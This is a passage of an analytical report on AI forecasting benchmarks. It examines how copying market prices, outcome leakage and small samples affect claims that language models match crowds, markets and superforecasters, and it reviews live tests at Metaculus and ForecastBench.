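Suppose a prediction market gives an event an 8% chance, and a bot looks up the market and answers 8%. The bot will get the same score as the crowd, whatever happens. If it does this on a thousand questions in a live test, it will match human accuracy without leaked outcomes or luck, but it will not have shown any forecasting skill of its own.

The crowd's forecast may be in the question prompt or the search results. It can also be in the training data, because many questions stay open for years. Paleka and colleagues cite a Manifold question on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasoning since May 2023. Paleka and colleagues call it circular to compare a model with a market whose forecasts it may have been exposed to. Comparisons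 between models can also be unfair if one has been exposed to more human forecasts than another.

### GPT-4.5 and the prices in its prompt

ForecastBench takes half of its questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In its tournament, the prompt for each of these questions includes the site's own forecast, which I call the price here.

*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by the benchmark's operators Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports that GPT-4.5 still led all models on market questions, even though it was released in February 2025 and several newer models had joined the benchmark since.

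The model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. On 26 of 122 questions it submitted the exact price, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. That many exact matches are hard to explain without copying, even though any two accurate forecasters will make similar forecasts.

A bot that looked up the current market price would have done better than models that copied the price they were shown, because those prices were typically ten days old when forecasts were due. Copying also made progress harder to see. The best scores on market questions improved by 0.015 Brier points a year when models saw the price and by 0.036 when they did not.

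### What copying scores on ForecastBench

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that Cassi's system had become the first to rank above superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers market questions a better test of human-like skill than its dataset questions because they often require judgment about novel events. In August, the pseudonymous Dominus asked how well a forecaster would do on them by just submitting the market price.

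The answer is on the *Brier Index* (higher is better), which ForecastBench calculates from a Brier score B:

index = 100 × (1 − √B)

Harford (2026) explains in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that a forecaster who gives every correct answer a probability of 68.9% scores 68.9.

Forecasters on ForecastBench answer different questions, so the benchmark adjusts for difficulty before it applies this formula. For each market question, it takes the forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. It then adds back the average of those market scores, which was 0.0769 in August. A forecaster who matched the due-date price would therefore score 72.26.

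The price in the prompt was less accurate because it was older. On 3,175 resolved questions, it had an average Brier score of 0.0843, compared with 0.0767 for the due-date price. Submitting it unchanged adds the difference of 0.0076 to B:

100 × (1 − √(0.0769 + 0.0076)) = 70.93

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
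| Anyone who submits the price in the prompt | 70.93 |
| Anyone who submits the due-date price | 72.26 |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The first two rows come from paired runs, in which ForecastBench gave its own models the same questions with and without the market price. The price improved 29 of 30 runs, by a median of 15.66 points. These models cannot search the web, and without the price they did little better than always answering 50%. When given the price, they would have done better on average by repeating it unchanged.

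Dominus also tested 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions, against the market. After correction for multiple comparisons, 442 were significantly worse than the market, and none, including Cassi and the superforecasters, were significantly better. About 90 entries were not clearly worse than the market. If all of them were exactly as good as the market, about two would look significantly better by chance without the correction.

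Dominus describes the 442 as worse than the price they were shown, but the test used adjusted scores, which compare each entry with the newer due-date price. An entry that copied the price in its prompt would on average score 0.0076 worse than the due-date price, so with enough questions it could be among the 442. The test also doesn't rule out that some entries beat the price in their prompts. Cassi led the due-date price by 0.022, and would lead the price in its prompt by about 0.030 if the ten days between the two prices made the usual difference on its questions. On the published leaderboard, 69 of 273 entries scored above 70.93, some of them probably by luck.

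The newer price is still a reasonable standard for bots that can search, since they could have looked it up. The institute gave Dominus this reason for using the newer price.

The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and their lead over the market had not changed. The newly resolved questions were harder, so the average market Brier score that ForecastBench adds back had risen by 37%. Dominus therefore recommends reporting the difference from the market in Brier points.

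That difference can also depend on the mix of questions. The average entry came closest to the market, or beat it, on questions priced near 50%. But when Dominus used the pattern among the stronger entries to reweight the superforecasters' questions to match the full pool, the superforecasters' lead changed only from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

### Resemblance is weak evidence of copying

Of 531 sets of forecasts, 77 correlated above 0.95 with the market price, and nine of those correlated above 0.99. One anonymous entry near the top of the leaderboard, red-lizard, was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of its forecasts.

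Dominus warns that a forecast matching the market price doesn't prove copying. Half of the market questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%. If the market price implies a 1% chance that the US will invade some country next month, a careful forecaster who has never seen the market may also say 1%. A match at 37% would be much stronger evidence of copying.

The paired runs are better evidence because they show what changed when ForecastBench added the price, but they cover only ForecastBench's own models. Outside teams don't publish their prompts, and nobody has run their entries with and without the price.

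The human forecasters saw the prices too. One superforecaster wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." If using the price disqualifies the bots, it should also disqualify the superforecasters.

### Scoring the edge over the crowd

Paleka and colleagues propose that benchmarks measure a system's *edge*, meaning how much better it forecasts than the crowd. A system that copies the crowd has no edge, so evaluators could show every system the market price without rewarding copying.

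A fair comparison between a model and a crowd uses forecasts made with news from the same period. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compares Manifold markets with models that cannot search. It uses the last market price before each model's training cutoff, because the closing price would reflect news from long after the cutoff. If nobody had bet by then, the paper uses the market's opening probability, which is 50% unless the creator changes it, so beating it doesn't show an edge over a crowd.

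A system can also be less accurate than the market and still know something the market doesn't. Suppose someone averages the two forecasts, giving the AI system a weight of w. The average has the Brier score

(1 − w) × market's score + w × AI's score − w(1 − w) × D

where D is the average squared difference between the two forecasts. For example, if the market scores 0.100, the AI scores 0.110 and they typically differ by 15 points, D is 0.0225. An equal mix scores 0.099, and a mix with 28% weight on the AI scores 0.098. Both beat the market.

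Some weighted average of the AI's forecast and the market price will beat the market whenever the AI's score is worse than the market's by less than D. A copier can't pass this test because its D is zero. A bot that copies the price and adds random noise can't pass either, because on average the noise worsens its score by exactly D. The evaluator should choose the weight on questions that aren't used in the test, since the best weight for any set of questions will always seem to help at least slightly on that set.

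*AIA Forecaster* reports that its system did slightly worse than the market on 1,610 questions from actively traded markets, but that forecasts combining the two did better than the market alone. This supports the claim that the system adds information, but not that it forecasts better than the crowd.

The main objection to scoring a bot only on its edge over the market is that public prices are legitimate evidence. Someone who wants the most accurate probability that a bill will pass has no reason to choose one that doesn't use a good market's prices. For that person, absolute accuracy is the right measure.

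A user can read the market price for free, so a forecasting bot is useful on a market question only if it improves on that price. Many questions have no market, such as whether a company's new product will ship on time, and a record built on copying prices is little guide to how well the bot will forecast them. Absolute accuracy on market questions is therefore a fair measure of a complete system with access to markets, but it is poor evidence of the bot's own judgment.

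### The Financial Times test on interest rates

The Financial Times test in which an AI system matched the market also included superforecasters. According to Good Judgment, the newspaper published the test in July 2026 and backtested the system on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from November 2024, with controls for the model's training cutoff. Harford, a columnist at the newspaper, also reports that the system matched the market.

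The system may have matched the market because it relied on market trackers. A week before the September 2025 meeting, for example, it listed Polymarket and the CME FedWatch Tool, which derives probabilities from futures prices, as anchors for its forecast. The Financial Times judged that the system could not yet identify where the market was wrong.

Before the September meeting, the superforecasters put the chance of a Fed rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was below 90% for a time. The Fed cut rates, so the superforecasters' forecast was better. But a 92% forecast that comes true has a Brier score of only 0.0064, so even a perfect forecast could beat the market by only about that much. Fortune (2026) reports that Kalshi traders put the chance of no change at 99% before the January 2026 meeting, which left even less room to beat the market.

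The Fed has eight scheduled meetings a year, so the test covered at most 14 decisions. Because there were so few and most were nearly certain, matching the market is weak evidence of equal skill. A system that mostly follows the market would also match it.

The human record on these decisions is longer. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* quotes an earlier Financial Times analysis in which superforecasters were on average 30% more accurate than futures in 2024–2025, and its *Monetary Policy Radar* quotes the newspaper as finding an advantage in 2023 as well. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket’s “Most Accurate” Claim* compares superforecasters with Polymarket on 25 central bank decisions. All three results favor the superforecasters, but two years contain only 16 scheduled Fed meetings, so one surprise could account for much of a 30% difference.

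### What a trading profit can show

Nobody can make money by agreeing with the market, so measuring profits seems to solve the copying problem. Paleka and colleagues recommend that developers test their final systems by trading live on prediction markets and publish detailed results by topic and time horizon.

If an event's true probability is 55%, a trader who pays 50 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it happens gains 5 cents on average before fees. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), a backtest for trading bots, gives Kalshi's fee for an immediate trade as 7% × price × (1 − price), or 1.75 cents at a price of 50 cents. The table shows how many independent bets at that price would give a test 80% power to detect a profit.

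| True probability | Profit before fee | Bets needed | Profit after fee | Bets needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 cents | 188 | 8.25 cents | 276 |
| 55% | 5 cents | 776 | 3.25 cents | 1,837 |
| 52% | 2 cents | 4,892 | 0.25 cents | about 313,000 |
| 51% | 1 cent | 19,592 | −0.75 cents | none is enough |

A forecaster with a small but real edge can therefore lose money. Offering a price and waiting for someone to accept it cuts the fee by three quarters, but the trade may never happen.

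Before fees, it takes fewer questions to detect a forecaster's edge over the market from profits than from Brier scores. If the market price implies a 50% chance and the forecaster correctly estimates 55%, showing that the forecaster has the better Brier score takes about 3,105 questions, four times as many as showing a profit. But a profit shows only that the price was wrong in the direction of the bet, not that the trader's probability was closer to the truth. Someone who estimated 95% would buy the same contract and earn the same 5 cents on average, even though 95% is a much worse forecast than the market's 50%.

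For investments such as shares, the usual measure is the *Sharpe ratio*, the average yearly return above that of a risk-free investment, divided by the standard deviation of yearly returns. Over T years, the average return lies S × √T standard errors from zero, where S is the true Sharpe ratio. Setting this equal to 2.8 gives the time needed for 80% power:

T = 7.84 / S²

A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1, which would be good for a fund, needs almost eight years of returns. One with a ratio of 2 needs two years, and one with 0.5 needs 31. Recording returns daily instead of yearly doesn't shorten these periods, because the average return depends only on where the portfolio started and ended.

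Making more independent bets helps a trader prove an edge sooner. A trader who places 100 of the 5-cent bets a year has a Sharpe ratio of about 1 before fees. With 776 bets a year, the ratio is 2.8, and one year is enough to show the edge. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that bots can bet on hundreds of markets every week, while a person may need hours to find and analyse one. A bot could therefore prove its edge within months, if its bets don't all depend on the same few events.

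This speed also helps explain how bots could earn large profits without beating the best humans in tournaments. A trader may make only a few thousand dollars from a wrong price before it is corrected, so a bot that checks many markets can earn more than a better forecaster who checks a few.

### Trading records from 2025 and 2026

Published research can highlight winners. *When Agents Trade* (2025) reports that one trading agent using GPT-4.1 earned 41% on Tesla shares, with a Sharpe ratio of 6.47, but no agent or model did best across all the assets tested. Over two months, the Sharpe ratio of an unskilled strategy has a standard error of about 2.4, so the best of 20 such strategies, if independent, would show a ratio of about 4.6 by luck.

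Reporting results for a whole group of traders avoids this selection. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. The models could search the web and keep notes, and they made decisions every 15 to 45 minutes. All six lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of their money, while a model that accepted the market's prices and never traded would have lost nothing.

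The same models also traded on Polymarket from 9 February and lost only 1.1% on average. On Kalshi they had to choose from 29 fixed series of markets, while on Polymarket they could search for any market. The periods and trading rules also differed, so the difference in returns doesn't isolate the effect of choosing markets.

Zhang and colleagues highlight one model that won 71.4% of its settled bets on Polymarket. This win rate is hard to interpret without the prices, because someone who buys contracts at 80 cents has to win 80% of the time to break even. Another model gained 6% in three days of simulated trading, which is far too short a period to mean much.

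The losses are good evidence that these models could not trade profitably on Kalshi with simple tools, but weaker evidence about how well they forecast. Zhang and colleagues valued open positions at the price a buyer was offering, so the losses include trading costs. The six models could also lose together on the same event. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are well behind the best ones available now.

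*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers many more traders, in two groups. In the first, 3,505 user-funded accounts traded cryptocurrencies for 21 days in February and March. In the second, user-created agents traded from June to August, mostly with simulated money. Neither group showed any ability to predict the direction of prices, and the second lost money and did worse than a benchmark of ordinary retail traders. All 3,505 accounts used the same model, Qwen3-235B, in a market with only 12 tokens, so they provide much less evidence than 3,505 independent traders would.

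Another way to prevent selection is to publish the bets before the outcomes are known. FutureSearch's *From Forecasts to a Portfolio* did this on 26 February 2026 with a simulated $100,000. The company's bot forecast 153 Kalshi markets and bet on the 24 where it disagreed enough with the price. FutureSearch counted only contracts on offer at acceptable prices, so it invested about $50,000. This is close to preregistration, although the post reports no returns and sets no threshold for success.

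FutureSearch's hope for a clear signal "within a month or two" was optimistic. The bot's probabilities differed from the market prices by 13 points on average. Even if those probabilities were exactly right, a test would need roughly 100 independent bets with gaps of that size for 80% power. Many of the bot's 24 bets also overlapped. Four of them, with almost a third of the money, favoured Jasmine Crockett over James Talarico in the Democratic primary for a Texas Senate seat, so a single election could decide whether the portfolio made a profit.

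## Backtested claims re-examined

The best-known claims that language models forecast as well as people date from 2024, before bots had trading records. Most are based on backtests. Readers can check each claim for the number of independent questions, the strength of the human comparison, the smallest difference the test could detect, and the ways the model could have learned the answers.

### Close to the crowd but measurably worse

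*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that searched the news, summarised the most relevant articles and averaged several forecasts, some from a model trained on earlier forecasts that beat the crowd. The test used 914 yes-or-no questions from five forecasting sites, all opened after 1 June 2023, by which time the models' training data had ended. The system's Brier score was 0.179 and the crowd's was 0.149. Without news, the best model scored 0.208.

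The paper gives each of the two main scores a standard error of 0.003, but warns that this is probably too small because it treats related forecasts as independent. It also reports an accuracy of 71.5% with a standard error of 0.7 points, which would require about 4,200 independent forecasts. The system made roughly 3,900 forecasts, on up to five dates for each of the 914 questions, so the calculation evidently counted every date as a new question. If forecasts on the same question succeed or fail together, the standard errors should be about twice as large.

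Even then, the crowd's lead of 0.030 is about 3.4 standard errors, and the minimum detectable effect is about 0.025. Halawi and colleagues also added related questions by splitting multiple-choice questions into several yes-or-no ones. The crowd's lead would remain significant unless the design effect reached about 3.

The paper's abstract describes this result as nearing the crowd. Nikos Bosse and three co-authors criticised the paper and three similar ones in FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*. They call it by far the best of the four, but point out that it treats 0.02 as a large margin elsewhere. The system's improvement over always answering 50%, which scores 0.25, was about 70% of the crowd's. FutureSearch sells AI forecasting and declares a conflict of interest.

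The abstract also mentions settings in which the system beat the crowd. The strictest includes only early forecasts with at least five relevant articles, on questions where the crowd's probability was between 30% and 70%. In that setting, the system scored 0.240 and the crowd 0.247. Based on the published figures, this lead is only about 1.1 standard errors if the two scores are uncorrelated. Neither score is much better than 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%, so neither set of forecasts was very informative on these questions.

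Halawi and colleagues controlled for leakage carefully for their time. A question about whether something will happen by a deadline can resolve early only if the answer is Yes, so they spaced the forecast dates using the planned closing date instead of the actual one. They still relied on date-limited news searches, and at least 3.8% of their dataset revealed the answers. But leakage would normally have helped the system, so it is unlikely to explain why the system did worse than the crowd.

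### A live test with 31 questions

Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, prevented outcome leakage by running a live test. They asked twelve language models each question three times, within 48 hours of its opening in a Metaculus tournament, and took the median forecast. The human forecast was the median from the tournament, in which 925 people took part. The preregistered main analysis found no significant difference between the two crowds.

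Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/11/24* (2024) quotes an average Brier score of 0.20 for the models, with a standard deviation of 0.12, and 0.19 for the humans, with a standard deviation of 0.19. The test had 60 degrees of freedom, the number for an unpaired comparison of two sets of 31 scores, so it ignored that both crowds answered the same questions. The standard error of the difference is 0.040. The minimum detectable effect is 0.113, which is larger than the human crowd's lead of about 0.06 over a forecaster who always says 50%.

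A paired test would have been more sensitive, but if the two crowds' scores had a correlation of 0.5, the minimum detectable effect would still have been about 0.084, which is larger than a gap of 0.03 like the one in the study of 914 questions. Detecting a gap of 0.03 with the unpaired test would have taken about 440 questions. Astral Codex Ten reasonably concludes that the two studies don't contradict each other.

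Schoenegger and colleagues also ran what they call an exploratory equivalence test and found the crowds equivalent within a margin that FutureSearch gives as 0.081. They describe the margin as a medium effect size, which by convention means half a standard deviation. They therefore based the margin on how much the scores varied, without arguing that smaller differences are unimportant.

A margin of 0.081 would matter a great deal. FutureSearch notes that a forecaster who knew every answer would score within that margin of one who gave each correct answer a 72% probability. Superforecasters' combined forecasts, at 0.146, would also be within it of the combined forecasts of all Good Judgment Open participants, at 0.195.

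FutureSearch's objection to the equivalence margin is sound, because with enough questions the human crowd would count as equivalent to someone who always answers 50%. But FutureSearch overstates the problem by saying the two would count as equivalent in this study. With 31 questions, the 90% interval for the difference between them would reach about 0.12, which is outside the margin.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* found that model crowds did much worse than a prediction market. It attributes the difference from the 2024 study's result to the humans in that study, whom it describes as generalists who answered once, without interacting and with no special stake in accuracy. This seems a poor description of people in a Metaculus tournament, who choose their questions and compete on accuracy. A simpler explanation is that the 2024 study's 31 questions were too few to reveal a gap between models and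 humans.

### The "superhuman" forecaster

In September 2024, the Center for AI Safety announced FiveThirtyNine, a forecasting bot that used GPT-4o to search for news, list reasons for and against an event, and estimate its probability. Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* that the bot's accuracy was 87.7% ± 1.4 on 177 Metaculus events, compared with 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd. They reasoned that crowds are mostly superhuman, so a bot that roughly matches the crowd is superhuman too.

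If accuracy means the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, the lead of 0.7 points is about one event out of 177. The standard error for 177 independent events would be 2.5 points, so the stated uncertainty is too small to include chance variation from the choice of questions. It may describe only how much the result varied between runs of the bot.

The bot's Brier score was initially worse than the crowd's, at 0.0999 compared with 0.0952. It moved ahead, to 0.0934, only after *Platt scaling*, which adjusts all of a forecaster's probabilities with a formula fitted to known outcomes. FutureSearch suggests that a fair comparison would apply the same adjustment to the crowd. In any case, if the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.10, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 0.021 or more, and confirming the bot's lead of 0.0018 would take about 24,000 independent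 questions.

Critics soon found ways the bot could have learned the answers. One of the 177 questions was whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. A commenter on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a version of the announcement posted on the forum LessWrong, searched Google for the topic with a date limit of October 2023. The first result was an article dated August 2022 that included updates from April 2024. The commenter later found that the bot's code tried to check when articles were last updated, so it may have rejected this one.

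The same discussion quotes Danny Halawi, lead author of the 914-question study, who ran the bot's published code on 324 questions opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd scored 0.141. If these scores vary as much as those in Halawi's study, the gap is about 3.7 standard errors. Halawi also found that GPT-4o knew who had become Speaker of the US House of Representatives in late October 2023, although Lu lists the model's cutoff as 30 September. The Metaculus dataset included a question about who would become Speaker.

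The test on new questions is strong evidence that the bot did not match the crowd in general, but weaker evidence that leakage explains the original result. The new questions were harder, since the crowd scored worse on them, and they may have been further from the model's training data. Halawi had also built a competing system, and one commenter wanted someone else to repeat the test before trusting it.

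The bot also made mistakes that could be identified without knowing the outcomes. It gave Iran a 35% chance of having a nuclear weapon before 2030 but only a 30% chance before 2040. It gave a 15% chance that two Californian teams would meet in the 2025 basketball finals, although all the Californian teams play in the same half of the league and only one team from each half can reach the finals. These mistakes make it harder to believe that the bot's average accuracy is superhuman, although they don't measure that average.

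One of the bot's developers replied that the screening for leaked articles had been stricter than critics assumed. In its announcement, the team acknowledged that the bot does poorly on very recent events and explained that "superhuman" meant only about as accurate as the crowd. Metaculus invited the team to enter the bot in its live tournament and offered to pay for the model.

FutureSearch also defines superhuman forecasting as consistently beating the crowd on many randomly selected questions from a good forecasting site, so the team's choice of standard was not the problem. Another paper FutureSearch criticises, by Hsieh and co-authors, used a weaker benchmark, Manifold prices, and let its models forecast at a later date than the market. The prices were from 15 April 2024, while the model forecasts were from an unspecified later date and relied on Google's date filter to exclude anything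 that had happened since.

### A mean compared with a median

Lu tested twelve models on 334 questions from a summer 2024 Metaculus tournament and concluded that the best models seemed to beat the human crowd but were far behind experts. OpenAI's o3 had a Brier score of 0.135, compared with 0.149 for the crowd and 0.0225 for the experts.

Neither conclusion follows from these numbers. The crowd's score of 0.149 comes from the 914 questions in the earlier study, so it reflects the difficulty of a different set of questions. Lu acknowledges that such scores are not directly comparable but still uses them to rank models against the crowd.

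The expert figure is a median over questions, while o3's is an average. A few bad misses raise an average a lot but barely affect a median. The experts' average score was 0.157, slightly worse than o3's.

The difference of 0.022 doesn't show that o3 was better than the experts, who answered only 157 of the questions. Its standard error is about 0.021 if the two scores are independent, and the minimum detectable effect is about 0.059. On a second set, the experts averaged 0.122 on 41 questions and o3 averaged 0.138 on 130. A comparison on shared questions would be much more informative. Many questions were also related, such as those on different ranges for the same inflation figure. Applying the average weight of about 0.7 from Metaculus's 2024 tournament would reduce 334 questions to about 230.

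The second set, of 130 questions, was meant to test for leakage. Lu collected the news for these questions on the day each one opened, but collected the news for the main set afterwards, using a date limit. The scores were similar, and Lu suggests that short summaries of articles may leak less than full pages. That is plausible, but for o3 this check could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.05, which is roughly the average inflation implied by the audit of Google's date filter.

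### Parity with superforecasters on old questions

*AIA Forecaster*, a report from the investment firm Bridgewater, made the stronger claim that its system equalled superforecasters. On two ForecastBench rounds that had already resolved, the system scored 0.108 and the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.111.

An advantage of backtesting on old rounds is that the system can answer the superforecasters' original questions, although the answers are already online. Hatch objects in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that ForecastBench now gives models different questions from the superforecasters'.

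The lead of 0.003 is far too small to detect. ForecastBench's 2024 human comparison used 200 questions. If paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.10, the minimum detectable effect is 0.020 with 200 independent questions and 0.014 with 400. Detecting a lead of 0.003 would take almost 9,000 questions. The result is therefore consistent with anything from a modest AI lead to a modest human lead.

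A small amount of leakage would also be enough to produce such a lead. If searches had revealed the answers to 3% of the questions, and those questions were of average difficulty, the system's score would have improved by about 0.003. Even if only 1.65% of search results leaked information, as the report estimates, this could easily affect 3% of the questions.

Bridgewater's team also ran a live test on 64 prediction markets in August 2025. The system scored 0.100, close to the market's score, and the team said that 64 markets were too few to tell the two apart. With the same assumed standard deviation, the minimum detectable effect is 0.035, about a third of the system's score. The test compared the system with market prices, so it provides no direct evidence about how the system compares with superforecasters.

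### A model trained on takeovers

By 2026, some developers were training models specifically to forecast. Jajal and colleagues trained GPT-4o on example forecasts for 1,244 past company takeovers. Another model, given each outcome, wrote these examples, citing only evidence available at the time but emphasising the evidence that turned out to matter. The trained model then forecast the 404 takeovers described earlier.

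The main comparison was with probabilities implied by share prices. If a company's shares were worth $40 before a $50 takeover offer and now trade at $48, the price implies an 80% chance that the deal will go through, ignoring interest and other complications. The trained model scored 0.151, compared with 0.199 for these market probabilities after Platt scaling and 0.186 for a conventional statistical model. The model's lead over the market was significant at the 1% level, so the standard error of that lead was at most about 0.019 and the minimum detectable effect was at most 0.052.

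These are *class-balanced* Brier scores, which give successes and failures equal total weight. Only about 14% of the deals ended badly for shareholders, so roughly 58 deals determine half of the score. This weighting makes the score improper, because a forecaster who believes a deal has a 90% chance of success gets the best expected score by reporting about 60%.

The comparison with the market still seems fair, because the scaling apparently adjusted the market's probabilities to the same measure. But the scaled probabilities typically differ from the original ones by 25 points, so the result shows that the model was better at this weighted task, not that its stated probabilities are more accurate than the market's.

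The limits on training cutoffs and web access protected against leakage better than the earlier backtests did. The system could read documents that mentioned share prices, but its forecasts correlated only 0.36 with the market's, so it wasn't simply copying the market.

The test still has two weaknesses. All the deals were announced within eleven months, so a change in competition policy or a market shock could have affected many of them. The test could also only include deals with known outcomes, so it probably left out slow deals announced late in 2025.

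Jajal and colleagues did not compare the system with human forecasters, and the main results from other trained models also lack this comparison. The start-up Mantic trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on forecasting questions and raised its backtested score from 38.6 to 45.8 on a Metaculus scale where always answering 50% earns zero. This brought it level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger general model at the time.

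### The claims side by side

The table lists average Brier scores, so lower is better. An asterisk marks a minimum detectable effect that relies on an assumed standard deviation. The rows use different questions, so the scores are comparable only within a row. Xu and colleagues decline to rank systems across papers, partly because many of the 12 benchmark papers covered in an audit left out important details of their methods.

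| Study | Questions | Control on leakage | Opponent | AI | Opponent's score | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halawi and colleagues | 914 | Date-limited news search | Crowd | 0.179 | 0.149 | 0.025 |
| Schoenegger and colleagues | 31 | Live | Crowd | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.113 |
| Phan and colleagues | 177 | Date-limited search, page filter | Crowd | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.021* |
| Halawi's rerun of the same bot | 324 | As above | Crowd | 0.195 | 0.141 | 0.041* |
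| Lu | 334 (experts: 157) | Date-limited news summaries | Paid experts | 0.135 | 0.157 | 0.059 |
| *AIA Forecaster*, backtest | Two rounds | Date-limited search | Superforecasters | 0.108 | 0.111 | 0.014–0.020* |
| *AIA Forecaster*, live | 64 | Live | Market | 0.100 | Similar | 0.035* |
| Jajal and colleagues | 404 | No open web | Market | 0.151 | 0.199 | At most 0.052 |

The largest differences are the easiest to trust. The margins of the crowd's two wins over bots in 2024 both exceed the minimum detectable effect, and the takeover model's win over the market is significant at the 1% level. None of the tests behind claims of parity could have reliably detected a difference of 0.01, and most would have missed one of 0.02.

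### Which findings survive

In the spring of 2026, Metaculus reviewed the claims that language models match superforecasters. It judged that leakage or statistical noise could still explain all of them, though it thought Bridgewater's report had come closest to ruling these out. Metaculus is not a neutral judge, because it runs a competing benchmark where its own professionals had always beaten the bots. Its review also predates the live results of July 2026.

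The calculations above support Metaculus's claim about noise. Its claim about leakage is less certain, because nobody has measured how much leakage changed most of these scores. Paleka and colleagues, who documented many of the flaws, say they have no proof that fixing them would lower the reported performance, but they argue that such scores are hard to trust while the shortcuts remain available.

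Comparisons between models are more reliable than comparisons with people, because all the models answer the same questions with the same news. In Lu's test, GPT-4o scored 0.188 and o3 scored 0.135, a difference of about 3.5 standard errors even without pairing. Both models would have had access to any leaked articles, so leakage is unlikely to explain the whole difference, although a stronger model might use the articles better. Training improved GPT-4o's score on takeovers from 0.201 to 0.151 with identical documents, while recalibrating its forecasts without retraining improved it only to 0.186.

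Several studies also found that models add information to human forecasts. Combining the 2024 system's forecasts with the crowd's improved the crowd's score from 0.149 to 0.146, and combining Bridgewater's system with market prices also improved on the prices alone. But a leaked outcome would add information too, so backtests alone can't establish that these gains came from forecasting skill. In the 31-question live study, showing GPT-4 and Claude 2 the human median made their forecasts 17% to 28% more accurate, but averaging the human and machine forecasts worked better still.

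Searching for news clearly improves forecasts, even without leakage. In Bridgewater's live test, where no search could find the outcome, removing search multiplied the Brier score by 3.6, to about 0.36, which is worse than always answering 50%. Some of the benefit of searching may have come from finding the market's own price.

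## Live tests at Metaculus and ForecastBench

Two live tests regularly compare AI systems with expert humans. Metaculus gives the same questions to bots and professionals at the same time. ForecastBench collected its superforecasters' forecasts once, in July 2024, and has since compared newer AI systems against those forecasts.

### How Metaculus compares bots with professionals

Each week, Metaculus draws some of the tournament's upcoming questions at random and gives them to ten professionals as well as the bots. In spring 2026, the professionals had three days for each question, and they could see each other's forecasts and discuss them in the comments. The bots answered during the last hour and a half of those three days. Only the forecasts standing at the end count, so a professional who answered on the first day and never returned could have missed almost three days of news that the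 bots could read.

Neither side could see the other's forecasts, but bots could still copy forecasts from elsewhere. When Metaculus surveyed bot makers after the second quarter of 2025, 7 of the 19 who replied had looked for forecasts on similar Metaculus questions or prediction markets. At least one of the 7 said it didn't help.

The table shows the average head-to-head score between the two teams' combined forecasts. A score of −20 means the bot team typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, for example 57% instead of 70%.

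| Tournament | Bots' score | 95% interval | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 15 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 14 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 15 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 12 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 5 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.4 to 5.9 | 9 |

The professionals won all six comparisons, and three of the wins were statistically significant. Metaculus also ran a bot tournament in fall 2025 but lists no comparison with professionals for it.

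The summer interval is calculated from the p-values Wilson reports. A two-sided p-value of 0.935 means the gap of 0.26 points was about 0.08 standard errors, so one standard error is about 3.2 points. Wilson also gives p = 0.784 for the change of 0.99 points since spring, which implies a summer standard error of about 3.1 points.

### What the last two tournaments could have detected

The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score, but it is weaker evidence of parity because its interval includes a 6-point lead for the professionals. The spring interval excludes any lead of more than about 5 points.

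These differences are larger than they may seem. A forecaster who says 60% for every coin flip scores, on average, only 2 points per question lower than one who says 50%. The gap reaches 5 points at a forecast of about 66% and 9 points at about 70%. Either tournament could therefore easily have missed a difference that would matter to someone who relies on the forecasts.

Pooling the two tournaments, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a score of −1.0 with an interval from about −4 to 2. If the professionals are really one point better and scores vary as much as they did in spring, a test would need about 2,600 questions to show the difference, which is equivalent to 26 tournaments of the same size. All these figures treat the shared questions as independent, because Metaculus gives each of them full weight.

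### The gap has shrunk

The bots' score improved by 18.8 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, which is about four standard errors.

The change in the mix of questions explains little of the improvement. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots scored lowest on multiple-choice questions, at −32.9. These made up 17 of the 93 shared questions that quarter and only 9 of 99 in spring. With the spring mix, the 2025 score would still have been −18.7. On yes-or-no questions alone, the bots improved from −14.8 to −2.5.

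Smaller changes are impossible to interpret. Metaculus pointed out that the true score could have been −15 throughout 2024 and 2025, even though the scores seemed to get worse. The bots were probably improving during that time, since a GPT-4o bot that Metaculus kept entering with only minor changes fell in rank from 4th of 55 to 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and finally 82nd of 96.

The professionals may have improved too. They had practised working as a team and had better AI tools for research, although those Metaculus asked thought the teamwork mattered more. A score of zero would therefore mean that the bots had caught up with humans who use AI.

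### What the average leaves out

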